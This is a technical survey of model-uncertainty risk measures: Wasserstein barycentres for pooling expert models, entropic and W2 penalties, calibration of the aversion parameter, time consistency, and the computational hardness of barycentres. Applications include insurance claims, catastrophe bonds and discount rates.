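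Simulations in the paper also show that the centre is easier to estimate than the weights. In one setting with five Weibull models, increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 observations cut the centre's average W2 distance from the truth by 78%, from 0.140 to 0.031. The total absolute error in the weights fell by 66%, from 0.84 to 0.28. With heavier tails, the centre's distance at 10,000 observations was 0.62, twenty times as large as in the first setting. Large insurance claims often have heavy tails, so insurers may need a lot of data.

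Androulakis and colleagues also applied the method to daily maximum temperatures in Thessaly, Greece. They used 35 sites as the "experts" for ten other sites and refitted the weights on a rolling three-year window. For nine of the ten sites, the fitted weights reduced the W2 distance from the following year's distribution by 70% to 75% on average, compared with equal weights. For the tenth, the reduction was 20% to 25%. Equal weights are a weak benchmark here because the sites have different climates. A stronger benchmark would be each test site's own temperatures over the past three years, which the fitting already uses.

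### Weights that reflect reluctance to move

Sometimes several parties must agree on one model, and none can impose it. The equally weighted barycentre is the natural proposal when all are equally willing to compromise, but Petracou and colleagues also consider parties whose willingness differs.

Let φᵢ(x) be the probability that party i accepts a model at a squared W2 distance x from their own, and let Φᵢ = −log φᵢ. If the parties decide independently, the probability that all accept is largest when the sum of Φᵢ(W2(Q, Pᵢ)²) is smallest. Differentiating with respect to the quantile g at each level gives

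Σ Φᵢ′ · (g − gᵢ) = 0.

The solution is a barycentre whose weights are proportional to Φᵢ′, the rate at which each party's resistance grows with distance. For φᵢ(x) = exp(−cᵢx), the weights are proportional to cᵢ. If the party who puts the mean at 120 is three times as reluctant to move as the party who puts it at 80, the agreed mean is 110.

Petracou and colleagues interpret these weights as bargaining power or authority. The weights need not reflect accuracy, and a stubborn party with a poor model gets a large weight. Parties also have an incentive to exaggerate their reluctance if they know how the mediator will use it.

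In *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty with a view towards environmental policy making*, Koundouri, Papayiannis and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to other kinds of opinion, such as curves of discount rates. They also consider parties who accept anything within a fixed distance of their own position. The mediator then looks for the proposal that minimises the largest distance any party has to move. If the parties' means are 80, 90 and 120, the proposal is 100, which gives the two extreme parties half the weight each and the middle one none. Equal weights would give 96.7.

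### Pricing a catastrophe bond

Petracou and colleagues apply the consensus argument to catastrophe bonds. Investors in such a bond receive extra interest, but they lose some of their money if a disaster causes losses above a set level. The extra interest depends mainly on the expected loss in the layer that the bond covers, say from a to a + h. To find this figure, one adds up the probabilities of exceeding each level in the layer:

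expected loss = ∫ P(L > x) dx, with x running from a to a + h.

Petracou and colleagues calculate it under the barycentre alone, without a penalty. When all the parties use extreme-value distributions with the same shape, the barycentre has that shape too, and its location and scale are the weighted averages of theirs.

The price can be far from what the parties expect. Suppose two parties have the models 80 ± 10 and 120 ± 10, and the bond covers losses between 130 and 150. The expected loss in this layer is practically zero under the first model and 0.83 under the second, so the average is 0.41. The expected loss under the barycentre is only 0.004. Adding a W2 penalty with γ = 20 raises it to 0.08, still a fifth of the average.

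Averaging quantiles moves the second party's distribution down by 20, which leaves almost none of it in the layer. An investor who believes the second model would refuse to buy the bond at the resulting price. The consensus argument doesn't address this objection because it bases acceptance on the distance between models rather than on what each party stands to lose.

### Inferring γ from choices

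We can infer γ from a manager's choices. For a loss equal to the risk factor, the W2 measure adds γ/2 to the expected loss under the barycentre. If that expected loss is 100 and the manager would pay at most 108 to get rid of such a loss, then γ = 16.

A second choice can test whether the penalty has the right form. If it does, doubling the position should quadruple the amount added to 32, so the manager should be willing to pay 232. A manager who would pay only 216 has a coherent attitude to the risk, but no single value of γ describes that attitude.

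Some of the 8 that the manager adds may reflect ordinary risk aversion, which has to be measured separately by asking about bets with known odds. γ reflects how much the person doubts this particular model, so a value inferred from bets on an urn is little guide to how far to distrust a flood model. A value inferred last year may also be out of date if the firm has since collected more data.

### Inferring γ from how easily data separate models

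Hansen and Sargent's approach is to guard only against models that the available data could not easily rule out. Suppose the reference model is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the worst-case model raises the mean by some amount m. A statistician has n independent observations and picks whichever model makes them more likely. The probability of picking the wrong one is

N( −m√n / 20 ),

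where N is the standard normal distribution function. The entropic measure with γ = 0.05 has m = 5. One can also work backwards and choose γ so that the probability of error is, say, 10%.

| Observations | Chance of error when m = 5 | Entropic γ for a 10% chance | W2 γ for a 10% chance | Capital for a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.256 | 25.6 | 112.8 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.081 | 8.1 | 104.1 |
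| 100 | 0.6% | 0.026 | 2.6 | 101.3 |

Setting γ = 0.05 is a modest precaution with ten observations, but with a hundred it guards against a model that the data would almost certainly have ruled out. The method also makes the two distances comparable, although their γs have different units.

The 10% is still a matter of judgement, but it is easier to discuss than a value of γ. The main difficulty is choosing n when the models come from experts. A manager has to judge how many independent observations the experts' knowledge is equivalent to, and for rare disasters the number may be close to one.

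### Inferring γ from a confidence level

A regulator may prefer to set a confidence level, as with Value at Risk. The entropic value-at-risk at level α is the constraint form with a limit of −log α on relative entropy. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, start from it because it turns a familiar percentage into a set of models. At the 5% level the limit is 3.0, and the capital for the normal loss above is 124.5, compared with 120.6 under Average Value at Risk. The matching entropic γ is 0.245.

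This 5% describes how far into the tail to look, not the probability that the true model lies outside the set. The limit is 3.0 whether the reference model is estimated from ten observations or ten thousand. A 95% confidence region for the mean instead reflects how uncertain the estimate is, and its relative entropy limit in this example is 1.92/n. It requires capital of 106.2 with ten observations and 102.0 with a hundred. A rule that includes a confidence level should therefore specify whether the level refers to the tail or to the uncertainty in the estimate.

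### Simulated insurance claims

Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos tested their measures on an insurer's total claims. The number of claims is random, and both its average rate and the size of each claim are uncertain. The true expected total is about 5,000. Each run has 5, 10 or 30 experts, who propose models that differ from the truth by small, medium or large random errors. The researchers pooled the models, found the worst-case model for each of six values of γ, and compared the expected claims under that model with the true figure. They repeated each case 1,000 times.

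With γ = 0 the worst-case model is simply the centre, and the mean relative errors are as follows.

| Experts | Disagreement | W2 | Entropic pooling | Simple averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low | 1.0% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| 30 | Low | 0.4% | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| 5 | High | 4.6% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| 30 | High | 1.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos conclude that W2 is the most robust measure because it is a true distance. But the errors of the other two methods are hard to explain. Averaging probabilities gives the same mean as averaging quantiles, so simple averaging should be almost as accurate as W2 here. If the average of five experts is off by 1%, a typical expert is off by about 2%, and no reasonable way of pooling them should be off by 13%. Both methods also improve when the experts disagree more, which is odd. Something other than the choice of distance probably causes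 part of the gap. The published table also contains a copying error, since the block for ten experts with medium disagreement repeats error figures from the block for thirty experts with low disagreement.

The W2 error grows with γ. With five experts and low disagreement, it is listed as 2.6% at γ = 0.01 and 13.6% at γ = 0.1, but the γ labels are doubtful. The results for small γ fit an average of 100 claims of 50 each. With those averages, the figure listed under γ = 0.1 matches the paper's formula at γ = 0.05, and the figure listed under γ = 0.05 matches it at γ = 0.02.

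Accuracy is best near γ = 0 because the experiment centres the experts' errors on the truth. The barycentre is then nearly right on average, and any caution pushes the estimate too high. If all the experts had been 5% too low, a γ that added 5% would have been the most accurate. The study therefore tests methods of pooling, not the value of caution, which would require experts who share a bias and an error measure that penalises too little capital more than too much.

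Readers also cannot use the table to compare the two measures at the same γ, because γ has different units in each. In the case with five experts and low disagreement, the estimate listed under γ = 0.05 is 5,257 for W2 and 10,485 for the entropic measure, but this difference does not show that W2 is less sensitive to the choice of γ.

### What θ = 10 means for the discount rate

Petracou and colleagues use an aversion parameter without calibrating it in their work on the social discount rate. They start from Ramsey's formula,

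r(t) = δ − (1/t) log( E[u′(C(t))] / u′(C(0)) ),

where C(t) is consumption at time t and δ is the rate at which society discounts future utility. The experts all use the same model of growth, calibrated to American data from 1929 to 1998, in which consumption grows by an average of 0.15% a month. They disagree about whether growth is currently above or below its average, and in one experiment also about how long such a departure lasts. An expert who thinks the economy is in a downturn expects growth to recover, so that expert's discount rate rises with the horizon. An expert who thinks it is booming has a falling rate. The barycentre gives a curve that takes all of them into account.

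Setting θ = 10, where θ corresponds to 1/γ, lowers this curve, mainly at short horizons. One can judge whether that value is reasonable from the worst-case model it implies. Suppose utility is logarithmic, consumption is 1 today, and every expert expects growth of 1.8% a year. In the worst-case model, consumption falls by 9% next year. Annual growth in the calibrated model has a standard deviation of about 2.7%, so this is about four standard deviations below the experts' forecast. The one-year discount rate falls by 11 percentage points.

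If the regulator instead wanted the worst case to be one standard deviation below the median, θ would have to be about 37 for next year and about 1 for fifty years from now, ignoring the persistence of booms and downturns.

### Keeping capital consistent over time

A firm revises its capital as information arrives, so the risk measure becomes a sequence. Let ρₜ(X) be the capital the firm requires at time t, given what it then knows. Föllmer and Penner (2006), in *Convex risk measures and the dynamics of their penalty functions*, call the sequence time-consistent if

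ρₜ(X) = ρₜ(−ρₜ₊₁(X)).

In words, the capital for a position today equals the capital for having to meet tomorrow's requirement on it.

They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on the penalties. Under any reasonable model Q, the sum of the capital and the penalty on Q must not be expected to rise:

E_Q[ ρₜ₊₁(X) + αₜ₊₁(Q) | information at t ] ≤ ρₜ(X) + αₜ(Q).

Consider a loss of 100 plus two independent normal shocks, one in each period, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. Under the entropic measure with γ = 0.05, the capital requirement is 105 today and 102.5 plus the first shock once that shock is known. Applying the measure today to this later requirement also gives 105, so the measure is consistent. Under the worst-case model, each shock has a mean of 5, and the penalty is 5 today and 2.5 after the first shock. Capital plus penalty is therefore 110 today, and its expected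 value after the first shock is 107.5 + 2.5 = 110. Under the reference model, the penalty is zero and expected capital falls from 105 to 102.5.

The constraint form fails the test if the firm uses the same limit in each period. With a limit of 0.125 on relative entropy, the firm must hold 107.1 today against the two shocks together. After the first shock, it will need 105 plus that shock, and covering that requirement takes 110 today, so 107.1 is too little by the firm's own standard for tomorrow.

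Reducing γ as knowledge improves can also break consistency. If the firm plans to halve the entropic γ to 0.025 after the first period, the original rule still requires 105 today, although 103.75 would cover tomorrow's requirement. The firm can restore consistency by first calculating tomorrow's capital with tomorrow's γ and then treating that capital as today's loss, which lowers today's requirement to 103.75.

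The choice of distance also determines whether the order of pooling and updating matters. Suppose two experts describe a quantity as 80 ± 10 and 120 ± 30, and both then see a measurement of 100 with an error of ± 10. Under W2, the manager pools the models by averaging their quantiles, which gives the barycentre. The mean is 96 if the experts update their models before the manager pools them, and 100 if the manager pools first and then updates the barycentre. With geometric pooling the mean is 94.3 in either order. A manager who uses W2 therefore has to decide in advance when to pool.

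### Learning and the decline of caution

Föllmer and Penner also study what happens as information accumulates without limit. They call a sequence of risk measures asymptotically safe if the limiting capital covers the actual loss, and asymptotically precise if it equals that loss. Time consistency does not guarantee asymptotic safety, so they derive further conditions on the penalties and acceptance sets. For a normally distributed loss, the entropic measure adds γ/2 times the remaining variance to the expected loss, and this addition falls to zero as the firm learns the outcome.

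Learning the outcome of one position is different from learning which model is right. Suppose two experts estimate the long-run average of an annual loss at 80 and 120, each with a standard error of 10, and annual losses vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10. As both update on the same data, the gap between their estimates shrinks from 40 to 20 after one year and to 4 after nine. With γ = √V, the capital added for disagreement falls from 10 to 1 over the nine years. This reduction is justified here because the experts converge on the truth, but the rule would lower the capital just as much if they converged on a shared mistake.

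Experts' opinions can also converge without new evidence. In the consensus procedure that Koundouri and colleagues propose, each party repeatedly moves to a weighted barycentre of their own position and their neighbours', giving more weight to opinions close to their own. If the experts who say 80 and 120 each give the other a weight of one quarter, they say 90 and 110 after one round. V falls from 400 to 100, and the rule γ = √V lowers the capital from 110 to 105. A manager who uses such a rule should therefore measure disagreement before the experts talk to each other.

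Ganguly and Křetínský propose a rule for software agents that learn about their surroundings as they act, such as a drone crossing a canyon in unknown wind. The agent has a belief b about which of several types of environment it is in, and mixes the corresponding models according to that belief. It then guards against every model within a Wasserstein distance of

ε = β·H(b), where H(b) = −Σ b(z) log b(z).

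H, the entropy of the belief, is largest when all types seem equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. The distance in this rule is the mean distance that probability must move, rather than the root mean square used in W2. Ganguly and Křetínský chose this distance over relative entropy because an agent that grows confident may assign zero probability to a disaster, and a limit on relative entropy then excludes the disaster. In their numerical check, raising the loss in such a disaster from 50 to 1,000 left the entropic value-at-risk unchanged but raised the Wasserstein measure by 807.5.

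The agent works backwards from the values of future states and beliefs, which avoids the inconsistency that a planned fall in γ can cause. In a simulated corridor with a hidden risk of storms, caution makes the agent do worse than one that knows the weather, by 8.4 when the calm and stormy types are equally likely and by 4.4 when the agent is 95% sure of calm.

In another example, though, the caution does not change what the agent does. The agent can sprint across a bridge, which earns 100 if the environment is benign and loses 1,000 if it is not, or crawl across safely for a smaller reward than a successful sprint. Ganguly and Křetínský find that, whatever the value of β, the agent should sprint once it is 98.3% sure that the environment is benign, the same threshold as for an agent that maximises expected reward. The rule deducts the same amount from both options, even though crawling is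 safe in either environment, so the deduction cancels when the agent compares them.

Entropy also does not depend on how much the types differ. An agent that gives equal probability to mean losses of 99 and 101 has an H of 0.69. An agent that gives equal probability to 80 and 120 has the same H, and so guards against errors of the same size.

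## When the supremum can be computed

A risk measure is usable only if its penalty reduces the supremum over probability models to a smaller problem, because no algorithm can try every model. Relative entropy and the W2 distance both do this, but they need different inputs and fail in different circumstances.

### Relative entropy and rare large losses

When the penalty is relative entropy divided by γ, the capital equals (1/γ) log E_P[exp(γL)], so a manager doesn't need to search over candidate models. The manager can estimate the capital by simulating N losses from P, averaging exp(γL), taking the logarithm and dividing by γ. This requires only the simulated losses, not a formula linking them to risk factors.

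The drawback is sampling error. For a normal loss with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the estimated capital is approximately

√(exp(γ²σ²) − 1) / (γ√N).

With γ = 0.05 and 10,000 simulated losses, the standard error of the capital estimate is approximately 0.11 when σ is 10, 0.58 when σ is 30 and 18 when σ is 60. If the mean loss is 100 and σ is 60, the true capital is 190 and the worst-case model has a mean of 280. The estimate then depends mostly on losses near 280, but only about 13 of the 10,000 simulated losses exceed that level.

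The estimate also tends to be too low, and it cannot exceed the largest loss in the sample. For a lognormal loss the true capital is infinite, but every sample gives a finite estimate, so a finite result from a simulation is not evidence that the capital is finite.

Importance sampling reduces the error by simulating from a model in which large losses are more common and then reweighting the results. If the manager simulates from a normal model with mean 250 and standard deviation 60, the error in the last case falls from 18 to 0.11. Simulating from the worst-case model would remove the error, but that requires knowing the answer in advance.

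When there are several experts, the geometric mean of their densities replaces P, so the manager needs those densities and not just samples from the experts' models. Reusing old simulations can also waste most of the sample. Suppose two experts forecast losses of 80 ± 10 and 120 ± 10, and the manager reweights 10,000 losses simulated from the first expert's model. For γ = 0.05, the worst-case model has a mean of 105, and the 10,000 reweighted losses are only as informative as about 19 drawn directly from that model.

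Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos simulate insurance claims but report no entropic result for γ = 0.1 in eight of their nine cases, without explaining why. They model expected claims as the product of two independent normal factors. The exponential moment of such a product is finite only if γ multiplied by both standard deviations is below 1, so the missing values may be infinite.

### A pointwise maximum for the W2 penalty

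Suppose the loss is L = Φ(Z) and the penalty is W2(Q, P)²/(2γ). Any candidate model Q results from moving probability from outcomes x under P to new outcomes y. The penalised expected loss is the average of Φ(y) − |y − x|²/(2γ) over the cheapest such plan. For a given x, this expression is at most

M(x) = sup over y of { Φ(y) − |y − x|²/(2γ) },

so the penalised expected loss is at most E_P[M(Z)]. Conversely, one can move every x to a point y that attains the supremum, or comes as close to it as desired. If a cheaper plan leads to the same model, the penalty is lower still. The bound is therefore exact:

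ρ(X) = E_P[ M(Z) ].

In *Risk measures based on weak optimal transport*, Kupper, Nendel and Sgarabottolo (2023) prove this for a broad class of transport costs. They point out that M does not depend on P, so once a manager has computed M, changing the reference model only requires a new average.

The best y may be far from x, so following the slope of the loss can fail. For example, suppose a contract costs the insurer 100 if a river reaches a height of 120, and the height under P is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The slope of this loss is zero on both sides of 120, so an algorithm that follows it leaves every outcome where it is and returns the expected loss of 2.3. With γ = 20, the risk is actually 87.5, because moving an outcome from 100 to 120, for instance, adds 100 to the loss and only 10 to the penalty.

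The condition for a finite risk with a quadratic loss extends to other losses. Kupper and colleagues show that the risk is finite if the size of the loss stays below a constant plus c|z|², with 2cγ < 1. If the loss grows like z³, M is infinite everywhere, because moving an outcome far enough always adds more to the loss than to the penalty. The risk is then infinite for every γ, even if the factor is 100 with certainty under P.

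The constraint form, which allows every model within a W2 distance r of P, needs one more number. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) gives a general duality result, which for W2 reads

sup over Q with W2(Q, P) ≤ r of E_Q[Φ(Z)] = inf over μ ≥ 0 of { μr² + E_P[ sup over y of { Φ(y) − μ|y − Z|² } ] }.

Any quadratic loss now has finite risk, because μ can be as large as necessary. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) explains that if the loss grows faster than the squared distance, the duality fails and the problem becomes intractable.

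*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) analyses how the growth of the loss also affects whether a worst-case model exists. Suppose P puts the factor at zero, the loss is z² − |z| and r is 10. Moving 1% of the probability to 100 gives an expected loss of 99, and moving 0.01% to 1,000 gives 99.9. The supremum is 100, but no model reaches it.

With many risk factors, finding the best y for every simulated x can be slow. Kupper and colleagues instead train a neural network to propose a shift for each x, maximising the average loss after the shift minus the penalty for shifting. A network cannot represent every possible shift, so it gives a lower bound on the risk. Other methods train networks on a dual problem and give upper bounds, so a manager who runs both can see how large the remaining error might be. Nendel and Sgarabottolo found that when γ is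 small, the pattern of shifts depends on the reference model only through a scaling factor, so a manager who changes the model can save training time by adjusting only that factor.

### Several experts and one risk factor

For one factor, the manager averages the experts' quantile functions to get g_B and then solves a separate problem at each level s. If the loss is smooth, the worst-case quantile g satisfies

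g = g_B + γΦ′(g).

Take the experts who say 80 ± 10 and 120 ± 10, with γ = 20 and the loss

Φ(z) = 10 log(1 + exp((z − 100)/10)),

a smooth version of a contract that pays the excess over 100. Its slope rises from 0 to 1 and is one half at z = 100, so the equation becomes

g = g_B + 20 / (1 + exp(−(g − 100)/10)).

To solve the equation, one inserts a guess for g on the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess. At the median, g_B is 100. A first guess of 100 leads to 110, 114.6, 116.2 and 116.7, and the guesses converge to 116.9. At that value the loss is 18.6 and the penalty is 7.1, which leaves 11.5.

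| Level | Barycentre's quantile | Worst-case quantile | Loss at the barycentre's quantile | Worst-case loss minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.6 | 88.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 93.3 | 106.3 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 100.0 | 116.9 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 75% | 106.7 | 125.3 | 10.9 | 17.5 |
| 95% | 116.4 | 135.9 | 18.2 | 26.7 |

Averaging the last column over all levels gives a risk of 12.5. The expected loss under the barycentre is 8.1, so ambiguity adds 4.4. The first-order expansion in γ gives a risk of 11.0, which leaves out about a third of that addition.

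The iteration converges because γ times the largest second derivative of Φ is 0.5, so each step at least halves the error. If this product exceeds 1, the equation can have several solutions. With γ = 60 and a barycentre quantile of 70, for example, it has solutions at 74.2, 100 and 125.8. The middle one is a local minimum and the other two are equally good maxima. Outcomes just below 70 therefore move to about 74, and those just above 70 to about 126. Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos state the equation only for small γ. For larger values, a manager should compare the penalised losses at all the solutions. The result is still a valid quantile function, because the best y never falls when x rises.

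### Several risk factors

With several factors, there are no quantile functions to average. Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos assume instead that all the experts use the same location-scatter family. Such a family contains every model of the form Z = m + S^(1/2)Z₀, where m is a vector, S is a matrix and Z₀ has a fixed distribution. The normal distributions, with mean m and covariance matrix S, are one example.

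Let h(m, S) be the expected loss under a member of the family, and let mᵢ and Sᵢ describe expert i's model. Setting the derivatives of the penalised expected loss to zero leads to a scheme that starts at the barycentre and repeatedly replaces m and S by

m′ = Σ wᵢmᵢ + γ ∂h/∂m,

S′ = S^(−1/2) T² S^(−1/2), where T = Σ wᵢ(S^(1/2)SᵢS^(1/2))^(1/2) + 2γ S^(1/2)(∂h/∂S)S^(1/2).

The second line of the published version is SS′ = T². It has the same solution, but the S′ it produces during the iteration is generally not symmetric and so cannot be a covariance matrix. When γ = 0, the corrected scheme finds the barycentre, and there are proofs that it converges. Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos argue that it should also converge for small γ if the loss is smooth enough.

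The scheme works well in the earlier example where two experts disagree about the spread of two factors and the loss is the product of the factors' deviations from their means. The correlation between the factors is zero under the barycentre, rises to 0.38 after one step, 0.59 after two and 0.75 after four, and converges to 0.80. Both standard deviations converge to 6.3, which gives the risk of 16.9 reported earlier.

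### What a restricted family leaves out

The scheme searches only the chosen family of models, whereas the definition of the risk measure allows every model. Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos present the two problems as equivalent, but their proof maximises only over the family and does not show that the worst-case model belongs to it.

For linear and quadratic losses, the expected loss depends only on the mean and covariance of Q. Among all models with a given mean and covariance, the member of the family is the closest in W2 to every expert's model at once, so it has the smallest penalty. The supremum over the family therefore equals the supremum over all models, and the figure of 16.9 is exact.

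For other losses, the restriction can lower the risk. For the earlier contract that pays the excess of Z over 100, with γ = 20, the true worst-case model moves only the outcomes above 90, so it has a gap between 90 and 110, which no normal distribution has. The best normal candidate has a mean of 118.5 and a standard deviation of 12.8, and it gives a risk of 10.17 instead of 10.83. A manager who restricts the search to normal distributions is therefore using a less cautious risk measure.

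### The difficulty of computing barycentres

Experts may also describe their models as lists of scenarios, each with a probability. The risk then depends on how one pairs the experts' scenarios. Suppose a candidate outcome y corresponds to scenario xᵢ of each expert i, and let x̄ be the weighted average of these scenarios. The weighted squared distance from y to the scenarios is |y − x̄|² plus the dispersion D = Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − x̄|². Choosing the best y gives

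ρ(X) = sup over pairings of E[ M(x̄) − D/(2γ) ] + V/(2γ).

A pairing is a joint distribution that gives each expert's scenarios the probabilities that expert assigned. With no loss, the best pairing minimises the average dispersion, and the corresponding points x̄ form the barycentre. Finding the best pairing requires solving a linear programme with one variable for every combination of scenarios. With 100 scenarios each, three experts require a million variables and ten require 10²⁰.

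Nobody is likely to find a method that avoids this growth in general. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2021), in *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute*, prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute V in time polynomial in the numbers of experts, scenarios and risk factors. Such an algorithm could also decide whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all connected to each other, which is a classic hard problem. The result holds even for equal weights, and a similar one covers approximations with a fixed absolute error. Polynomial-time algorithms exist if either the number of risk factors or the number of experts is fixed.

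Many programs use a fixed grid to avoid searching for scenario locations. *Robust Wasserstein barycenter* (2026) notes that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. With ten points per factor, a grid for ten factors has ten billion points. The paper instead uses a fixed-point method that moves the points of the barycentre. *Provably convergent stochastic fixed-point algorithm for free-support Wasserstein barycenter* (2025) develops such a method for continuous models that need not belong to a parametric family.

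Wang and Xie (2025), in *Closing the Gap*, found the first polynomial-time method that can come within any chosen percentage of V. It averages scenarios from only t randomly drawn experts, instead of one scenario from every expert. This brings the expected result within a factor of 1 + 1/t of the optimum. For ten experts with 100 scenarios each and t = 3, there are at most a million candidate points instead of 10²⁰. The method is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns absolute errors. It becomes slow at high accuracy, because the exponent in its running time is inversely proportional to the permitted percentage error.

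A small percentage error in V can matter for a risk measure. If V is 400 and an approximate barycentre is within 10% of the optimum, its mean can be off by √40, or about 6.3. For a loss equal to the factor, this would change the capital by the same amount. The true barycentre's mean is the weighted average of the experts' means, so the manager can easily shift the approximation to that mean, leaving only errors in its shape.

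Limiting the barycentre to a few points makes the problem harder. With a single expert it becomes k-means clustering, which is NP-hard even in the plane. *A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound* (Cheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reduced the best guaranteed factor for a fixed number of dimensions from about 5 to about 3. A guarantee this loose may be acceptable for summarising data, but it is weak for a centre that determines capital.

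### Worst-case versions of other risk measures

The supremum so far has been of expected losses. Several papers from 2026 instead take the supremum of another risk measure over a set of models.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions or Quantiles?*, study spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles of a loss with weights that never fall as the loss rises. Average Value at Risk is one of them. One can search for the worst case over quantile functions or over distribution functions, and they recommend whichever makes the set of permitted models convex. A limit on the W2 distance gives a convex set of quantile functions, while a limit on relative entropy gives a convex set of distribution functions. Requiring a mean of 100 and a variance of exactly 100 also gives a convex set of distribution functions, because a mixture of two such models has the same mean and variance. The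 corresponding set of quantile functions is not convex, because averaging two of them can lower the variance.

The quantile form makes the calculation very short in some cases. Suppose the permitted models lie within a W2 distance of 10 from a normal model with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Average Value at Risk at the 5% level averages the top 5% of outcomes, so the worst-case model shifts only those outcomes, each by 10/√0.05 = 44.7. The risk rises from 120.6 to 165.3.

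Gao and colleagues derive formulas for harder combinations, such as a W2 limit together with a minimum level of Average Value at Risk. Where no formula exists, they give algorithms that repeatedly project a trial solution onto the valid quantile functions or densities. They also simplify a portfolio problem with many assets when the reference model is jointly normal and the permitted models have the same means and a limited relative entropy. In that case, one number, calculated once, gives the worst-case Average Value at Risk of every portfolio.

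Jiang, Zhang and Zou (2026), in *Extremal Mean-Variance Functionals over Wasserstein Balls*, solve the case of a manager who adds a multiple a of the variance to the expected loss. The worst-case model within a W2 distance r is the reference model with its mean raised by r cos θ and its standard deviation by r sin θ, where

tan θ = 2aσ + 2ar sin θ.

For the same normal model with r = 10 and a = 0.05, the worst-case mean is 104.7 and the standard deviation is 18.8. The value rises from 105 to 122.4. Restricting the search to a location-scatter family does not affect the result here, because the criterion depends only on the mean and variance. Jiang and colleagues show that when the criterion weights quantiles differently, the worst-case model generally changes shape as well.

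A worst-case model can also be implausible. If a manager knows only that a loss has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the largest possible Value at Risk at the 5% level is 143.6. The model behind this figure allows only two losses, 97.7 and 143.6. Liu, Vanduffel and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Distortion Risk Metrics with Wasserstein and Unimodal Constraints*, exclude such models by requiring a single peak and a limited W2 distance from a reference model. The single-peak requirement alone lowers the bound to 128.1. The paper also gives an algorithm for the worst-case quantiles under both requirements.

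### Requirements of each penalty

| Penalty | Formula | Data needed | Main cost | When the risk is finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, one model | (1/γ) log E_P[exp(γL)] | Losses simulated from P | One average, with a large error if rare losses dominate | E_P[exp(γL)] is finite |
| Relative entropy, several experts | The same under the geometric mean G | The experts' densities | Normalising G, then one average | The experts' models overlap and E_G[exp(γL)] is finite |
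| W2, one model | E_P[M(Z)] | A sample from P and the loss at every possible outcome | One maximisation per sample point | The loss grows more slowly than z²/(2γ) |
| W2, several experts, one factor | The same under the barycentre | The experts' quantile functions and the loss function | One maximisation per quantile level | The same growth condition |
| W2, several experts and factors | The best pairing of scenarios | The experts' joint models and the loss function | Exponential in general, but a short matrix iteration for quadratic losses in a location-scatter family | The same growth condition |
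| W2 limit r, one model | Minimum over μ of the dual | As for W2 with one model, plus r | As for W2 with one model, repeated for each trial value of μ | The loss grows no faster than a multiple of z² |
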